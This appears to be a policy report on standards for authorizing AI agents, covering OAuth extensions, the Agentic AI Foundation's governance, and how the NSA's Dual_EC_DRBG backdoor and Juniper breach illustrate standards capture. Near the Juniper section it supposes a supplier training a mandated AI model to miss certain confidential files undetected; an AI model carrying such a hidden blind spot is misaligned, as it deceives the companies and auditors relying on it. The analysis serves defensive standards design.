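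Dick Hardt doubted that OAuth had the right foundation for agents and is promoting a separate protocol, AAuth, which had three deployments and four more planned. Pieter Kasselman wanted to separate quick fixes for existing OAuth systems from infrastructure changes that could take nearly a decade. The group's proposed work programme includes both finishing OAuth 2.1 and developing new ways to delegate authority to agents, according to the IETF.

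*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include engineers from OpenAI and Okta, would apply or extend existing standards instead of defining new protocols. *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth 2.0 and what agents need, but also proposes extensions to address them. The two drafts therefore differ less than they first appear to, and only Hardt's proposal starts from scratch.

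A draft extension from the summer shows how engineers could add a control without replacing OAuth. DeCock (2026), in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL*, observes that nothing in current OAuth would stop an agent with a valid token from sending a $5,000 wire transfer. Under the draft, the bank would refuse the transfer and return a signed description of it. The authorization server would show that description to the right person and, if they approved, issue a token for that transfer alone.

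DeCock points out that the agent cannot misrepresent the transfer, because any change to the description would invalidate the bank's signature. Lee's mail service could do the same for the email to Ana. Services that don't need this step could skip it, so a mistake in the draft would affect only those that had adopted it.

### Which mistakes people could repair cheaply

OAuth's developers could add PKCE or discourage the implicit method without changing what any service's scopes meant. Each service could set its own date for enforcing the change, though it might have to wait for apps that relied on the service to update. WEP's replacement depended on thousands of network owners installing an update or buying new equipment. Dropping the password rules required no new equipment, but managers, trainers and auditors had to change their habits.

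Flaws in the optional parts of a standard are easy to fix only if somebody eventually removes the bad parts. OAuth's implicit method still needed a formal warning twelve years after its publication, and MCP kept its flawed OAuth registration method as a fallback. Kubernetes developers could remove PodSecurityPolicy 16 months after deprecating it because they controlled the software it ran in. Nobody has that control over all agent products, so a standard for them would need a removal date for each old version from the start.

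An old standard can also survive as a formality, as P3P did when websites sent made-up codes to satisfy Internet Explorer. A company's agents could likewise keep sending approval requests that nobody reads, because an assessor's form still has a box for them.

### The cost of going without

Before OAuth, a website that wanted to import a user's contacts often asked for the user's email password. Even the early, flawed versions of OAuth gave websites a safer alternative. If its developers had waited for all the corrections in RFC 9700, people might have kept handing over their passwords for years.

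Wi-Fi also shows the value of a temporary standard. The Wi-Fi Alliance based WPA on an unfinished IEEE draft, which gave owners of older equipment better protection about a year before the full standard was ready. Researchers later found weaknesses in WPA too, but by then the Alliance had a successor. TJX was still using WEP two years after WPA became available, so an earlier replacement would not have helped without pressure to install it.

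A company can protect its agents with rules outside the model before a shared standard exists, as Shi and colleagues did in their experiments. Waiting for a standard therefore mainly hurts companies that would use a shared control but cannot build their own.

That cost could change the result of the adapter calculation. Suppose a shared control, available a year earlier, saved each of the 500 companies €10,000 in losses. The benefit of early adoption would rise from €860,000 to €5.86 million. If companies had to rewrite their rules by hand after a mistake, waiting a year would be better only if the chance of a serious mistake exceeded 55%, compared with 8% before. Agents have not been in offices long enough for anyone to know the real figure.

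### What suppliers could fix now

Suppliers could agree now on an interception point just before a tool call. Makers of several rival coding agents have already put one there, so the standard would mostly describe existing practice. It should also specify what happens when the policy engine does not respond. Microsoft's other interception points could remain optional until companies have more experience with them.

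The outline of the decision request is another low-risk choice, and the AuthZEN API already defines one. Each request should include its version and mark any field that the policy engine must be able to process. Without that mark, an older engine might ignore a new "confidential" label and allow an email that a newer engine would block.

Choosing a single policy language would bring much less benefit, because most of the saving in the calculation does not depend on it. A wrong choice could also force every customer to rewrite its rules.

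Names need more care because they appear inside those rules. A program can replace one name for the recipient's address with another, so a mistake there is about as serious as those in the middle row of the table. A program cannot reliably replace "external" or "destructive" if companies have used these words in different senses. Suppliers could therefore standardize the names of plain facts now and label the rest as experimental.

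A broad baseline is the riskiest, because auditors would turn it into a checklist. A rule that a person must approve every outside email, for example, would lead to the careless approvals that NIST has warned about. A small baseline about technical access would be safer to adopt early. Each rule could also lapse after two years unless its drafters published evidence that it had prevented harm, so that auditors could not keep enforcing a rule that had lost its support.

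## What a captured standard would cost

A bad rule can also last because it benefits the people who wrote it. Most authors would be glad to fix the honest mistakes in a premature standard, but the flaw in a captured standard brings its authors money, customers or information, so they have a reason to defend it and sometimes to hide it. The best-documented case is a random number generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) brought into international and American standards in 2005 and 2006. The bodies now writing rules for agents share some of the weaknesses that made this possible, but nobody has shown that a sponsor has captured any of them.

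### A test for capture

Large companies employ many of the engineers who understand a standard and make the products that have to work with it, so their presence on a committee proves little. Five questions show where capture could happen:

- Who pays for the work?
- Who writes the first draft?
- Who votes, and who can block a decision?
- Who certifies products, and against whose tests?
- Who is affected but absent?

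If one party dominates most of the answers, capture is possible. To show that it has happened, a critic must also show that the text departs from what the evidence supports in a way that serves the people who controlled it.

NIST's old password rules departed from the evidence, but they would not count as capture because NIST gained nothing from them. Short-lived website certificates would not count either, because there were good technical reasons for the change, even though Google supported it and runs a certificate authority that already automates renewal.

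Suppose a cloud company drafts a rule that an agent may send email only with an identity token from an approved service, and its own service is the only one approved. If tests show that rivals' tokens are just as hard to forge, the rule is evidence of capture. But if they are easy to forge, the rule might be sound even though it brings the company business.

### How two related points could hide a back door

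Encryption keys must be unpredictable. To make them, a computer collects a little physical randomness and expands it with a program called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator holds a secret number, its state, from which it calculates each output and the next state. Some outputs become secret keys, while others are sent over the network unencrypted, for example as one-time values at the start of an encrypted connection. Anyone who could work out the state from a public output could calculate the keys that followed.

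The NSA's generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, used two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together. Adding P to itself s times gives sP. A computer can do this quickly, but recovering s from P and sP is too hard in practice. With s as the current state, each step worked like this:

1. The generator calculated sQ and released most of one coordinate as its output.
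2. It calculated sP and used one coordinate as the next state.

The two results look unrelated. But suppose the designer knew a secret number d for which P = dQ. Then:

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

The designer could therefore multiply the point behind a public output by d and obtain the next state. The generator omitted 16 bits of each output, so the designer would have to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Nobody else could do this without finding d.

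The designers could have ruled out this trick by using a fixed formula to derive Q from a public text, so that nobody could choose Q to match a known d.

### The warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG

In *Dual EC* (2015), Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen reconstruct the history from emails, drafts and patent files. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that the designers could have generated Q in the safer way, but "NSA kyboshed this idea". He added that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

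By January 2005 two researchers at the Canadian company Certicom had identified the back door, and the company applied for a patent on ways to use and avoid it. According to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the problem that year to the American standards body ANSI, which was drafting a parallel standard. The NSA replied that it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted devices that already used them to be eligible for government certification.

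In March 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen reported a separate fault to NIST, a noticeable bias in the outputs. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved on his attack in May. Releasing far fewer bits at each step was the obvious fix and would also have closed the back door, but NIST published the standard in June without correcting the bias.

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, had also adopted the generator by then. In 2003, 19 of the 24 voting countries approved an ISO draft that left out the generator. The United States objected to the whole document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included it. The standard ISO published two years later also included the generator.

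NIST's certification rules made the problem worse. The standard explained how users could create their own points but advised against it, and a product could get government certification only if it used the NSA's points. A vendor that created its own points, which was safer, could not have sold that product to customers who required certification.

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow publicly described the possible back door in August 2007. NIST told the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number, and it kept the generator. Dozens of commercial software libraries offered the generator, though most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use it. RSA Security had made it the default in its BSAFE library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default.

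In September 2013 the New York Times reported that internal memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. NIST (2013) then strongly advised against using the generator. NIST (2014) dropped it from the draft guidance the following April, more than six years after the public warning, and Barker, Feldman and Witte (2015) describe the final revision, which omits it.

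Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, gave an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the agency wanted the generator for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow. Nobody has published d or proved that the NSA kept it. But George's account doesn't explain why the agency blocked a safer way of choosing Q or paid RSA to make the generator a default.

The case meets every part of the test. The NSA supplied the design and the points, paid for adoption and benefited from the certification rule. The public documents did not name the agency as the designer, and outside reviewers had six and a half weeks to comment on NIST's draft. The final text kept a known bias and points whose origin was secret, and both would help an eavesdropper.

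### What the generator cost Juniper's customers

Juniper Networks sold NetScreen devices, which protect a company's network and encrypt traffic between its offices. In 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to the devices' software. Juniper used its own Q and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers an attacker needed.

In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the software and found that the second generator never ran. Two parts of the program shared a counter, and one part set it to its final value before the other could start. The same release lengthened the public one-time values from 20 to 32 bytes, which was enough to reveal the generator's state to anyone who knew d. An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing that the second generator was idle.

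In 2012 intruders replaced the Q in Juniper's code with another, presumably one for which they knew d. Juniper unknowingly shipped the altered software until December 2015. To confirm the danger, Checkoway and colleagues bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q and decrypted connections they had recorded. Testing the device's output would not have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before.

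Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that Juniper used the generator because the Pentagon, a major customer, required it for some future contracts. Its sources for this were three Juniper employees and a former US intelligence official. People involved in Juniper's investigation attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposes all cyberattacks.

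Nobody can measure the damage. As of 2021, Juniper was the only publicly known victim, and it had warned customers that they could not tell whether anyone had decrypted their traffic. The weakness may have helped American spies, but it could also have exposed American secrets, because US military agencies were among Juniper's customers.

The earlier calculation of when to wait for a standard depends on time exposing mistakes, so it does not work for this kind of flaw. NetScreen devices ran for seven years without their normal behaviour revealing anything wrong.

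A back door would be hard to hide in an agent rule written in Rego or Cedar, because anyone can read the rule. The risk would be greater if a standard required the use of one supplier's AI model to identify confidential files. The supplier could train the model to miss certain confidential files, and testers who didn't know which files to try would see nothing wrong.

### How ISO members stopped Simon and Speck

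In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power. The United States proposed them to ISO the next year for a standard on such "lightweight" encryption. Two members of the NSA's design team became the project's editors, so they handled objections to their own work.

Experts from other countries asked why the designers believed the ciphers were secure. The NSA published an explanation in June 2017, four years after publishing the ciphers. Such a cipher scrambles data in repeated rounds, and its security margin is the share of rounds that known attacks cannot reach. The NSA put the margins at about 30% on average and above 25% in every case. ISO experts calculated from the figures in the NSA's own paper that no version of Speck had a margin above 18.2%. The editors said the experts had misunderstood the paper, but declined to explain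 further.

An ISO project cannot advance over sustained opposition, and in doubtful cases the committee may treat a two-thirds majority as consensus. The proposal went through three ballots:

| Ballot | Countries in favour | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Mid-2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Early 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The second ballot passed the threshold, but serious objections remained, so the committee called a third. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight countries voted to cancel the project, four wanted another ballot and four abstained.

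The NSA may have lost support for a sound design because of what it had done with an earlier one. The committee said its refusal was not a judgement on the ciphers' security, and the NSA attested that it knew of no way for itself or anyone else to exploit them. According to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, ISO still published two standards in November 2018 for using the ciphers in radio tags, which companies use to track goods.

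ISO had also accepted Dual_EC_DRBG by national vote, so voting rights were not enough to prevent capture. By the time ISO considered Simon and Speck, experts knew about the earlier case, asked for reasons, and persuaded enough countries that the answers were inadequate.

### Why honest bargaining is slow

This kind of resistance takes time, even when nobody is trying to sabotage a standard. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the IETF from 1993 to 2003, when the internet was becoming a business. He measured the share of each committee's participants who came from private companies, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

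Simcoe used IETF documents that do not become standards as a comparison group, to separate the effect of commercial conflict from ordinary publishing delays. These documents come from the same committees and pass through the same steps, but nobody has to endorse a winner.

Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation was associated with 7.8 more days to agree on a standard. The private share rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months for a typical standard. Proposals from academic and non-profit authors took three to six months longer, perhaps because these authors had less to offer in a compromise.

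The comparison group makes the result more convincing than a simple correlation, though busier committees may also have taken on harder problems. In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because the design improves as people argue. The delay is excessive only when the winner gains a private advantage and can't easily compensate the losers. Microsoft and the AuthZEN group might save time by trading concessions, for example if Microsoft adopted AuthZEN's request format and the group added Microsoft's `transform` verdict.

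Simcoe's result also means that slow progress is weak evidence of capture, because a single dominant sponsor could finish much sooner than evenly matched rivals. Speed doesn't prove domination either, since rivals sometimes want the same thing. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic launched their joint MCP extension for app interfaces less than two months after the Agentic AI Foundation began.

### Who decides at the Agentic AI Foundation

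The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), charges $350,000 for Platinum membership, or $370,000 if the company does not already belong to the Linux Foundation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members*, the benefits include a guaranteed board seat and influence over the budget and over which new projects to accept. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took all eight Platinum places at the launch, so another company could buy the same influence only if one of them left.

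Each Platinum member also appoints one person to the technical committee, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley, who works for Amazon, chairs the governing board. The foundation set up seven working groups, including one on identity and trust and one on security and privacy. Nalley writes that a Platinum member chairs each group, but later in the post he says the chairs come from the Platinum and Gold tiers. By June, members in general could chair working groups and propose new ones, according to *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026).

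The technical committee meets every two weeks, and anyone can attend or watch the recordings. Granados reports that membership had reached 190 organisations by May, including universities and government agencies. But Gold members share one board seat, and Associate members have no vote. The eight Platinum companies have different interests. Bloomberg and Block are large users of agents, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to host them.

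The technical committee decides which projects may join, but it does not write MCP. Under rules the project adopted in 2025, anyone may propose a change to the protocol, the core maintainers decide on it, and the lead maintainers can overrule them. Individuals hold these posts, not companies, so a Platinum fee does not buy a vote on the format of a tool call. But most maintainers have employers, and a company can gain influence by paying several engineers to work on the protocol.

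The test can be applied to MCP's flawed early method of registering clients, which saved the makers of AI applications from registering with every service by hand. The specification was weaker than the evidence warranted, in a way that suited some of its sponsors. But small developers benefited too, and the maintainers moved to another method within eight months, so haste explains the flaw better than capture does. The case for capture would be stronger if the maintainers had rejected a working fix because it would have lost their employers customers.

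The foundation could face a conflict of interest if it began to certify products, because selling certificates would give it a reason to make them necessary. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes an anonymous commenter's opinion that MCP was too immature for a foundation and that such foundations earn money from events, courses and certifications.

### Microsoft's toolkit and the EU committee

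Microsoft pays for its Agent Governance Toolkit, writes most of it and decides what goes in. In April 2026 Microsoft said agent governance was "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and that it hoped to move the toolkit to a foundation. It gave no date, and it is unclear whether the move has happened. Other companies can copy the code under its open licence, but they cannot make Microsoft accept their changes.

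The content so far shows little sign of capture, since the toolkit works with competitors' agent frameworks and policy languages. A more worrying sign would be a new verdict or identity check that worked fully only with Microsoft's own management products.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the 143 members of the EU's AI standards committee come from industry and about 9% from civil society. The European Commission defends that balance.

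Both sides have a point, but neither figure shows who controls the outcome. National standards bodies, not individual experts, cast the formal votes. A multinational can still send staff to committees in several countries, while a consumer group may struggle to fund one expert. The European organisations that represent consumers and workers can comment on a draft but cannot vote on it. The decision to skip some final ballots also removes a chance to object.

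To prove capture, critics would have to find a requirement that the evidence does not support and that favours the companies involved. Only EN 18286 has legal effect so far, so most of the texts are not ready for that test.

### Four likely harms to users and small developers

**A captured standard could require certification that only large suppliers can afford.** If a certificate cost €30,000, a supplier with 100,000 customers could recover that by charging each of them 30 cents, but one with 100 customers would have to charge €300. The gap would widen if each new version of the AI model needed another test. PCI DSS reduces this burden by letting most small merchants assess themselves, and Let's Encrypt can offer free website certificates because it automates the checks. For agents, a free public test would be safer than a self-assessment questionnaire, because customers could repeat the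 test themselves.

A captured standard could contain rules that favour one cloud. It might require a policy engine to answer within a few milliseconds, which a cloud's built-in engine could do but an independent engine on another network could not. It might also require session details that only one platform records. One useful safeguard is the IETF's requirement that a specification have at least two independent implementations that work together before it receives the highest status. For agent standards, at least one of these implementations should come from a company that does not sell cloud services. Microsoft's 2009 promise of equal access for its security rivals is another precedent.

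**Weak defaults.** Suppliers want their agents to finish tasks without constant interruptions, so they may prefer a default that lets an unlabelled tool run. Many customers would never change it, just as many users of RSA's library probably never chose a random number generator. An open competition would make it harder to hide a poor default. NIST opened one in 1997 to replace its ageing encryption standard, invited cryptographers worldwide to attack the 15 eligible designs, and in 2000 chose one by two Belgians. A standards body could test competing default rules against the same recorded attacks and ordinary tasks. The result would be less clear-cut than for a cipher, because companies disagree about how many interruptions are acceptable.

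A captured standard could require logs that expose users. When Lee's agent emails Ana, an auditor may need to know which rule applied and who approved the message. If the standard also required the full text, and the agent's supplier stored the logs, the supplier would gain a record of its customers' correspondence. Ana would have no say, since she is neither the supplier's customer nor a member of the standards committee. PCI DSS already limits what companies store by banning them from keeping card security codes. An agent standard could similarly keep the message text out of the supplier's log and let Lee's company store it separately for investigations.

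### Safeguards in the process

The Simon and Speck ballots support requiring designers to explain their design choices and letting a large minority block a draft. They also suggest that designers should not edit the standard that would adopt their work. All three safeguards slow standardization, and a rival could abuse the right to block. A committee can limit that abuse by requiring objectors to give technical reasons, as ISO does when a country votes against a draft.

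The people who certify products should be independent of those who write the rules. NIST's programme for testing configuration scanners used outside laboratories, whereas NSS Labs sued AMTSO over vendors' influence on testing rules. Even an independent laboratory can test the wrong thing, as Juniper's customers learned. A laboratory for agent controls should therefore try forbidden actions and confirm that the control ran, not just that the software contains it.

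Absent groups need money as well as an invitation. The EU already helps fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. An agent foundation could likewise fund a few independent security researchers and give them votes.

A standards body also needs a quick way to withdraw a bad rule. When NIST dropped Dual_EC_DRBG, it told federal buyers to ask suppliers whether their products relied on the generator and, if so, to have them reconfigured. It also opened its own procedures to review. Vendors could have acted years earlier if certification had allowed them to replace the NSA's points. An agent standard could avoid this problem by letting vendors replace any component whose workings outsiders cannot inspect without losing certification, provided the replacement passes the same tests.
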